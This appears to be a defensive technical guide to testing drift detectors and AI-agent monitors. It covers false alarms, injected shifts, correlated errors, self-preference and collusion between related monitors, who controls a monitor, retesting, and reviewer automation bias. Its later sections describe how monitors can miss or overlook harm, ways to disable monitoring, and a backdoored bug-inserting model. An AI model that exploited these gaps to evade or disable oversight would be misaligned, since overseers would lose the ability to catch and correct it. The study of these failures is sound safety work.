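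With very large samples, a test can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of the customers when the bank builds its model and 50.5% of a later sample of 100,000. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but hardly any bank would care about half a percentage point. It therefore makes sense to decide in advance how much change is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the stability index with a test of whether any group's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points.

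### Adding up small changes over time

A small but lasting change can stay below the line every week. Sequential detectors catch such changes by accumulating evidence. One of these, Page–Hinkley, works as follows:

1. Take each day's value and subtract the average so far, plus a small allowance for ordinary variation.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. Raise an alarm when the total has climbed more than a set limit above its lowest point.

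Suppose a model has long rejected 10% of applications, the allowance is one percentage point, and the limit is ten. If the model starts rejecting 13%, the total rises by about two points a day and reaches the limit in about five days. A lower limit would trigger the alarm sooner but also cause more false alarms. Because the average includes the new data, it can shift along with a slow enough change, so that the alarm never goes off.

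ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Users don't have to choose the window's length in advance.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used the cumulative sum, a relative of Page–Hinkley, on two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They ran the products on past scans from two trusts in the UK's National Health Service. For each scan, they estimated the chance of a positive finding from the patient's age and sex, then scored the product's finding by how much more or less likely it would be if the odds had doubled. If the expected chance was 10%, doubled odds would make it about 18.2%. A positive finding would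 then add ln(0.182 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.60, to the sum, and a negative one would subtract about 0.10. The sum tends to fall when nothing has changed and to rise when the odds have doubled. To set the alarm limit, they simulated 5,000 stable runs for each type of finding and chose a value that about 5% of the runs would cross.

The detector raised few alarms, but nobody had injected a change of known size, so the low number of alarms is weak evidence about what it would miss. The team could report these results for only one of the two sites, because the platform had deleted the other site's monitoring data after 30 days. A company that wants to test its detectors on past data has to keep that data for longer.

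### Replaying stable history

The first test of a detector is to run it over a past period in which the model's accuracy held steady, as if the data were arriving live. Dividing the length of the period by the number of alarms gives the average time between false alarms, so six alarms in a year means one about every two months. The tester should set the alarm threshold using a different period, for the same reason that test cases should stay out of a watcher model's prompt.

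Overlapping windows make false alarms harder to count. A detector that tests the latest 14 days of data every day reuses 13 of those days in the next test, so one chance fluctuation can cause alarms on several days in a row. The tester should count that run of alarms as one false alarm.

Historical data can also be less stable than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues ran their detectors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found a difference between the training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set. The alarm was correct, but the difference was unimportant. To count only the alarms caused by chance, a tester can pool the cases from the two periods being compared and split them again at random, which removes any real difference between the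 groups.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, checked how often drift detectors for chest X-ray models raise false alarms. For each combination of model and detector, they drew 30 pairs of samples from the same unaltered images and got one or two alarms. These results are consistent with a false alarm rate of 5%, but 30 pairs are too few to confirm it, because the 95% confidence interval for two alarms in 30 pairs is 0.8% to 22%.

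This check matters even more for language models, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of a system by the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes, for instance from answering to refusing. That share can be above zero even if the versions are identical. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an earlier comparison of OpenAI models in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A tester has to know how often a version disagrees with itself before concluding that a 5% change between versions reflects a real difference.

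### Ten false alarms a day

A detector that tests many features at once will raise false alarms constantly unless someone corrects for the number of tests. If a company tests 200 features every day at the 5% level, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 alarms a day even when nothing has changed, and staff would soon stop reading them. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with no alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500.

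The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, whether or not the features are related. That can still mean a false alarm every 20 days. To get about one a year, each test would need a level of roughly 0.0014%.

The correction makes the detector less sensitive. For a typical statistic, lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.025% raises the alarm threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.7, so a shift in a single feature has to be nearly twice as large to cross it. Rabanser and colleagues found that testing each dimension separately with the correction worked about as well as one joint test of all the dimensions, although they had expected the lower sensitivity to hurt performance.

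A company can also reduce the number of tests, for example by testing only the model's outputs or the few features that affect them most. Running many sequential detectors likewise makes false alarms more likely. Luis and colleagues set their 5% limit separately for each finding and direction, so a product with ten findings would have 20 charts, and about one of them would cross its limit by chance.

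### Injecting shifts of known size

Next, the tester deliberately changes some data and checks whether the detector raises an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues did this with two collections of small images. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, altered some to fool the image classifier, and removed images of one class to make that class less common. They applied most changes at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or all of the images. The best detector applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with the Bonferroni correction, to the probabilities that the classifier gave to each class.

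| New images | Small shifts detected | Medium shifts detected | Large shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

A claim that a detector "catches drift" means little without the kind and size of the shift and the number of cases. The removal of images of one class was detected only 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. The faintest noise was detected 10% of the time even with 10,000 images. But missing noise too faint to affect the model is not a failure, so the tester should also measure the model's accuracy at each noise strength.

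Real data can supply more natural shifts. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a 2023 study of a model that reads X-rays, tested its drift detector on images from a different manufacturer's equipment. The p-value fell from 0.41 without the change in equipment to below 0.001 with it.

The same approach works for language models. Companies often use a model hosted by another company, which may change it without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting such changes as a statistical test and judges it by its false alarms, misses and cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues altered five open models in 58 ways each. They fine-tuned the models, deleted some of their weights or added noise, roughly doubling the size of the change at each step. Their detector repeatedly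 sends the model the letter "x" and compares the average log probabilities, which are the model's scores for each possible next word or word fragment.

| Detector | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 92% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Comparing the text of answers | 67% | $146 |

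The cheapest detector could pick up a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable models on the gateway OpenRouter returned. It also responds to changes in the provider's hardware or software, which may make no difference to users. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found dozens of likely changes, but the method could not show which ones mattered.

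Kaplan measured behaviour directly. He asked models 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. He compared samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and the 95% interval included zero in 38 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would give. He also calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. It was about three percentage points for a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Any report of "no drift" should include the smallest detectable change, because the test may have been too small to detect the drift.

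### Measuring how long an alarm takes

To measure detection delay, the tester injects a shift starting on a known date in the replayed history and counts the days until the first alarm. The result can depend on the date, so the tester should repeat this with many start dates and include the runs that produced no alarm. The tester should report the delay alongside the average time between false alarms, because lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent.

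Much of the delay comes from waiting for enough cases. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). In one experiment, they replaced a growing share of a sample with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images, the detector raised an alarm once they had replaced 40% of the sample. If half of the original patients were men, that would bring the share of men to 70%. With 500 images, the detector raised no alarm even when they had replaced 50% of the sample. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

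Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients, which a single overall figure would not show. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% with patients aged 65 and over. This may be partly because young patients were only 6% of the population, so replacing 5% nearly doubled their share, whereas replacing 30% with older patients raised theirs only from 62% to 73%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector was better at noticing extra inpatients, who were already the majority, than extra outpatients.

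Kore and colleagues tested their drift detector on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, and it detected the shift late. The detector compared 30-day blocks of images and had to use longer blocks when too few patients came in.

A long window helps a detector find a small, lasting change but can dilute a brief one. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they pooled the pandemic data, but with a 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

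### Checking whether alarms predict a loss of accuracy

A detector can pass all these tests and still be useless if its alarms are unrelated to the model's accuracy. To check, the tester needs past periods for which the right answers are now known. Suppose there are 50 such weeks, and the detector raised an alarm in ten of them. Accuracy fell by more than the company tolerates in four of those ten weeks and in two of the other 40. The detector's precision is then 40%, and its recall is four out of six, or 67%. With only six bad weeks, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 22% to 96%, so most companies will also have to rely on injected shifts.

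Subasri and colleagues partly did this with a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They chose their detector using artificial shifts, then tried it on real changes in laboratory testing. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which helps diagnose heart attacks, but it did when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. Those alarms would have been worth acting on, because the model became worse at ranking patients by risk after the changes. For patients with nervous system diseases, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of this ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.26 after one of the changes.

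Badea and colleagues found a much looser connection. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two detectors on two models. One detector monitored the model's internal representation of each image, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its answers. The other monitored the answers. The representation detector flagged 97% of the altered sets and the output detector 52%, but the more sensitive detector was no better at indicating harm. The researchers tried to predict how much each alteration worsened the model's probabilities, measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what was true). Predictions based on the change in the model's average probabilities were off by 0.007 on average. Assuming that each alteration did the average harm of other alterations gave an error of 0.015, and predictions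 based on the representation were no more accurate than that.

The Brier score favours detectors that monitor the model's probabilities, because it is calculated from them. When the researchers instead measured harm by how well the model ranked patients, the representation gave the best predictions. The result is also limited because both models fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, and the alterations were software edits, not changes at a real hospital. A tester should decide which loss of accuracy matters before choosing a detector.

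Regulators haven't settled what should follow an alarm either. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI medical devices in use, what triggers a closer assessment, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. The FDA noted that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. But it described the document as a basis for discussion, so the document doesn't give hospitals an alarm threshold or testing procedure.

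### Harmless drift that raises alarms

Badea and colleagues also produced harmless drift on purpose, by moving a model's internal representation only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. The model's outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places, and the output detector never raised an alarm, but the representation detector did all six times.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar case from ordinary use, in which a credit model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry. The inputs have changed, but nobody has become less likely to repay. The model may also start giving worse predictions, but because the customers are the same, the bank should correct the input before it considers rebuilding the model.

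An alarm should therefore prompt a check of the model's accuracy, which needn't take many labelled examples. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to tell new images from old ones, then checked the original model's answers on the images that the second model most confidently classified as new. If the answers are still right, the shift is probably harmless. This took only one labelled example for every 100 to 1,000 images. For a language model, the statistic in *RADE* similarly gives a reviewer a list of the requests whose outcome changed.

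### Harmful change that raises none

Concept drift is the obvious cause of missed changes, but a harmful change can also be visible in principle and absent from the statistic that the company watches. In a follow-up experiment with two other models, Badea and colleagues shifted the internal representation in directions that did affect the answers. The model's probabilities got worse, and the output detector caught all four of the larger shifts. The representation detector, so sensitive to harmless changes, caught none of them. (With the original two models, it had caught five of six.)

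Averages can hide changes too. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the average predicted risk may not move if one group of borrowers becomes riskier and another becomes safer. Kaplan found that an overall score across all his questions would have missed changes concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

His main result is a more troubling example. He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the change in how often the model turned down resources or power it didn't need.

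| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

At 75%, a company that tested only with reasoning on would have found no drift, even though its test could detect a change of about three points. If it later switched reasoning off to save money, the model would behave much worse without any further change to its weights. The share of harmful answers to medical questions would rise from 2% to 42%. Kaplan studied two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Still, a tester can easily run the same questions in every setting the company might use.

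Measured accuracy can stay flat while real accuracy falls. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model on the same mix of patients each month. Suppose the mix is 90 men and 10 women, and the model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 6.5%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true error rate becomes 18.5%, but the monthly check will still give 6.5%. A detector that monitors the patient mix would reveal the problem.

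This also affects how to interpret their COVID-19 result. The X-ray model's measured performance barely changed during the first wave, but that does not establish that the drift was harmless. The measure covered 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19 itself, and software had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports. The model could have performed just as well on those findings while being of little help with COVID-19. To rule that out, somebody would have had to label a sample of the new patients' X-rays by hand.

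## Keeping the monitor independent and retesting it after changes

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it watches, or a similar one, may misunderstand a task in the same way. If the agent deletes a folder because it misread the engineer's request, the monitor may misread the request too and see nothing wrong with the deletion. Test results also go out of date when someone changes the agent, the monitor or the agent's work.

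### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases, and that a case reaches a reviewer if either monitor flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of the bad cases. If their misses are correlated, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

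missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor catches only 45% of what the first missed, instead of 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its monitor. If each would get 10% of a set of decisions wrong, the monitor will catch 90% of the agent's mistakes when their errors are independent, but only 45% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. This calculation applies only to honest mistakes. An agent that sabotages its work on purpose hasn't misunderstood anything, and the concern is that the monitor might judge it too leniently.

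There is good evidence that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, across 130 models and after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, better monitors will be less independent of the models they monitor.

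These studies used exam questions, so the correlation between the errors of two monitors reading agents' transcripts could be higher or lower. A tester can measure it by running both monitors on the same bad cases. If each monitor misses 10 of 100 cases and both miss six of the same ones, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.56.

### Whether a monitor from another company helps

Buying the monitor from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose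 from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a particular pair makes more sense than relying on company names. Company names can also mislead, as Kim and colleagues found when a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

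Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single model did as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on the other two.

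A majority vote is a poor way to combine monitors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company that wants to miss fewer cases should therefore escalate a case if any monitor flags it. This would cause more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 0.1% of harmless cases could together flag up to 0.2%, which would double the reviewers' queue.

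There is also a strong case for using the best available model as the monitor, even if it is related to the agent. Suppose a company has a monitor that misses 10% of bad cases and wants to add another. A strong, related model misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's. A weaker, unrelated model misses 30%, with a correlation of only 0.1. By the formula, the first pair misses 3.8% of bad cases and the second 4.4%, so the related model is the better addition even though it shares far more of its errors. Its advantage would be much larger if the company could afford only one monitor, because it would miss 5% of bad cases rather than 30%.

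### Leniency towards a model's own work and its relatives'

A monitor related to the model it checks might be able to recognise a fault but judge it more leniently. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a Llama model's right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, a model's score rose with its similarity to the judge, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They note that this correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

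A judge can appear to favour its own family of models when that family's answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of models compare pairs of answers, with no judge rating its own. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen seem strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing how different judges rated the same answers showed that all four families favoured their relatives, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and that Qwen and Yi did so equally. Much of this preference may come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61% after an adjustment for how predictable each judge found the text.

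*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) covers a task closer to flagging faults than choosing between answers is. Judges decided whether work met requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass failed work if it was their own. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but it was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio is probably so large because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. It may not reflect favouritism, since a model that could see the bug might not have written it. Either explanation would make GPT-5 more likely to miss faults when the agent it monitors also runs on GPT-5.

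Not every model is lenient towards its own work. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared nine models' scores with human ones and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), monitors had to tell true accounts from altered ones, and a monitor from the watched model's own family scored about the same as an unrelated one.

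How the company presents the work to the monitor may matter more than which model it uses. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and then rate them. The chance that a model scored a working patch above a faulty one was 99% when it rated its own patch in a fresh conversation, but 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the request for approval followed on from their own work. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

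Simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, so a test that does only this would probably miss the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. In Anthropic's test of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. That result is therefore less reassuring than it seems. A test on stored transcripts can also miss the bias, which was much weaker when another model had written the patch.

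The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, accepts that a model can review its own output. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) advises audit firms that a second prompt with different priorities and objectives can make such a review meaningful, and that different models can catch more because their biases differ. The FRC offers no measurements, but the 99% figure from Khullar and colleagues supports its position if the review takes place in a fresh conversation. The figure is weaker support for reviews within long agent sessions, which Khullar and colleagues did not test.

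On this evidence, a company can reasonably use a related model as its main monitor if that model reads transcripts best. The company should show the monitor each transcript in a new conversation, as someone else's work, and have an unrelated model or a person check a sample of the transcripts it passes.

### Looking for collusion

Collusion would be worse than leniency, because the monitor would recognise the harm and hide it. Anthropic considered this possibility for Mythos Preview, since other Claude models had graded and monitored it throughout its training and testing. Anthropic concluded from two checks that collusion was unlikely.

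First, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings, including the monitoring of training. They chose a "substantial minority" of these transcripts at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's scores. A colluding monitor would give bad transcripts low scores, so people who read only the high-scoring ones would never see them. The researchers did not find many important misses, or any sign that a model had tampered with scores.

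Anthropic gives the hours spent but not the number of transcripts read. If the researchers read 500 and chose 150 of them independently of the scores, finding no collusion in those 150 would rule out a rate above about 2% of such transcripts. Even that would be weak evidence against a monitor colluding only when another model does something serious, because a sample of ordinary transcripts would contain few such cases.

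In the second check, Anthropic created those occasions by staging scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, but acknowledges that the scenarios were few, written by a model and probably not very realistic. It also relied largely on Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results, even though the check was for collusion among Claude models. With so few scenarios, people could have done the grading instead.

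A stronger test would compare a related monitor with an unrelated one on the same transcripts, as Awuni and colleagues did with judges. Suppose that both monitors read 100 bad transcripts from the watched agent and 100 from an unrelated agent:

| | Watched agent's transcripts flagged | Unrelated agent's transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Related monitor** | 80 | 90 |
| **Unrelated monitor** | 75 | 80 |

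The related monitor flags ten fewer of the watched agent's transcripts, but the unrelated monitor also flags five fewer, which suggests that those transcripts are harder. The other five may be due to leniency or collusion, which the test can't separate, although a gap that small could also be chance. Khullar and colleagues point out that a monitor can behave as if it were colluding without intending to, and a company has to fix the gap either way.

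Anthropic also argues that models which rarely misbehave can supervise one another if their failures are independent. Independence is hard to establish for models that share a developer, much of their training and perhaps a flaw.

### Who controls the monitor

The teams around a monitor can also compromise it. A team that wants to release an agent has a reason to raise the threshold, because flags cause delays. The monitor's developers have a reason to test it on cases that it handles well. Either team can bias the results in its favour without acting in bad faith. Someone outside both teams therefore needs to make three decisions, or at least be able to object to them.

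| Decision | Who should make it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | Whoever answers for the harm that the agent could do | A record of each change and its expected effect on recall |
| When to switch the monitor off | An engineer on call, for a few hours; someone outside the agent's team, for longer | An automatic restart and an alert to the owner |
| Which cases go into the test set | A tester who reports to neither team | The monitor's developers see scores, not cases |

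An engineer needs to be able to switch off a blocking monitor, because a faulty one can stop everyone's work. Restarting the monitor automatically keeps a short emergency from becoming a permanent gap in monitoring like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

An agent must not be able to turn off its monitor, because the monitor's independence would then depend on the agent leaving it alone. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but also that the monitoring pipeline "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". It thought the model was unlikely to exploit them without being told the details. A company should test this by giving an agent its normal permissions and asking it to stop the monitor.

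Outside reviewers add independence that no reporting line inside a company can. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly, but objected to the reasoning in several places. It disagreed most about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model has harmful aims. An outside reviewer can publish such disagreements more easily than an employee can. The value of an outside review still depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and whether the company could veto publication.

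### What should trigger a retest

A company should retest the monitor after any change that could affect what the agent does, what the monitor reads or how it judges.

| Change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | It makes different mistakes or describes them differently |
| New version of the monitor's model | Its scores shift, so the old threshold no longer fits |
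| New prompt or input for the monitor | It checks some things better and neglects others |
| New tool or agent program | The agent can do harm in ways that the test set doesn't cover |
| New type of use | Harmless work looks suspicious, or harmful work looks normal |

Even a change of prompt can justify a retest. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated customer support agent. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, but these flags were uninformative because it had no way to tell the faulty runs from clean ones. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. But it was still bad at checking the reply. Of four promises that the agent might invent, it caught one every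 time and the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. A retest that covered only faulty steps would have missed this weakness.

New tools can bring out behaviour nobody has seen before. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had used the same external memory file across several sessions. The pre-release audit didn't detect the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring did. Anthropic notes that such a model would do no harm in the company's current internal use, but that a new tool or agent program could change that. A company that gives its agents a shared memory should therefore add test cases that run over several sessions.

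### Comparing the old and new versions

The retest starts with a regression set, a fixed collection of bad and harmless cases that the tester runs on every version of the monitor. The tester should compare the versions case by case. Suppose the old version catches 90 of 100 bad cases and the new one catches 82, having lost ten cases and gained two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The drop might look like chance if the tester compared only the two recall figures, because their 95% intervals overlap. The ten lost cases may also have something in common, such as a type of deletion that the new prompt doesn't mention.

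Stored transcripts don't help when only the agent has changed, because the same monitor reading the same transcripts will give much the same verdicts. The regression set should also include the tasks that produced the transcripts, so that the tester can run the new agent on them and have people label the results. These new runs also test for the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which appears mainly when a model judges work it has just produced.

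The regression set helps find what a change has broken, but the company can't take its reported recall figure from that set, because it has used the set to choose between versions.

The next step is to run the old and new monitors side by side on live traffic while the company still relies on the old one. Suppose that over two weeks they process 100,000 transcripts. The old monitor flags 200 and the new one flags 260, including 150 that both flag. Experts then read the 160 transcripts that only one monitor flagged, without being told which monitor flagged each one. If six of the 50 that only the old monitor flagged are bad, switching would mean missing those six. The company can fix the new monitor, keep both, or accept the loss if the new one catches more bad transcripts that the old one missed.

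Two weeks may be too short if the agents do unusual work at the end of each month or quarter. If the old monitor has a serious fault, the company should replace it immediately and make the comparison afterwards on stored transcripts. In either case, the comparison will not reveal the bad cases that both versions missed, and two versions of one monitor are likely to share many misses. The tester still needs to sample some of the 99,690 transcripts that neither flagged.

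### Setting a latest date

Some changes don't trigger a retest because nobody notices them. A provider may update a hosted model without notice, or employees may start using a coding agent to handle customer data. The company therefore needs a deadline for the next retest even if nothing seems to have changed. The FRC lists the passage of time among the reasons an audit firm may recertify an AI tool.

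If a monitor breaks on a random day, it stays broken for an average of half the testing interval before a scheduled retest can reveal it, or about six months with yearly tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. A company whose agents can delete production data might choose quarterly tests, with a shorter regression test every week.

People will postpone a retest when they are busy if nothing enforces its date. The monitor's approval should therefore expire on that date. If no one has retested the monitor by then, the agents it monitors should lose their riskiest permissions, or need a person's approval to use them, until someone does.

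## When the monitor and the human reviewer disagree

When a monitor and a human reviewer classify the same case differently, either can be wrong. A company that always sides with the reviewer will count some correct flags as false alarms, but it gains nothing from the review if it always uses the monitor's result.

### What each combination of verdicts can mean

| | Reviewer says bad | Reviewer says harmless |
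|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags the case** | Probably bad, unless the flag swayed the reviewer | A false alarm, or a bad case that the reviewer dismissed |
| **Monitor does not flag it** | A miss, if the reviewer is right | Probably harmless, unless both missed the same thing |

Suppose the monitor flags an agent for deleting a folder of test results, and a reviewer dismisses the flag. The log shows the same dismissal whether the reviewer knew that an engineer had asked for the deletion or was on the eightieth flag of the day and had stopped reading after the first page.

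If an engineer reports a bad deletion that the monitor did not flag, and the report is right, the company has proof of a miss. It should then check whether the monitor received the transcript, because a gap in coverage needs a different fix from a bad judgement.

Companies rarely learn how many of a monitor's flags their reviewers dismissed by mistake. Breast screening programmes can learn this about their own decisions, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a further step called arbitration settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI system on the past mammograms of 45,602 women (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, and the researchers checked the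 decisions against 39 months of medical follow-up.

The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI's recall for 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it, so 96% of their dismissals were right. But those 93 missed cancers equal about a quarter of the 356 that the whole process, including arbitration, found. Reviewers can therefore be right about nearly every flag they dismiss and still miss a large share of the bad cases.

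### Why most disagreement stays hidden

If people read only flagged cases, the bottom row of the table stays empty. The only disagreement they can see is a dismissed flag, which usually counts against the monitor. The company may conclude that the monitor is too sensitive and raise the threshold, which causes more unseen misses.

Leigh Coney, a consultant, makes a similar point in RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026). False alarms annoy people until someone fixes them, but a miss leaves no record of a decision. The damage may also surface in another department, for example when a missed fraud leads to a disputed payment weeks later. Coney offers no data, but if the argument is right, a simple check would be to compare the monitor's log with records of damage from every department.

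AuntMinnieEurope describes a hospital evaluation that examined both kinds of disagreement. The AI read 9,547 cases without affecting anyone's care. Human readers then reviewed the cases that only the AI would have recalled and those that only the radiologists had recalled. A company can do the same with its agents if reviewers also read transcripts that the monitor passed, which they need to do anyway to estimate how much it misses.

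### How people respond to a monitor that stays silent

Seeing the monitor's verdict may change a reviewer's own. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

Even experts can make many omission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the UK's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the medical term for recall) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions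 influence reader performance on mammography*.

The readers' eyes also settled on parts of these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may have looked at much the same areas and judged them more leniently.

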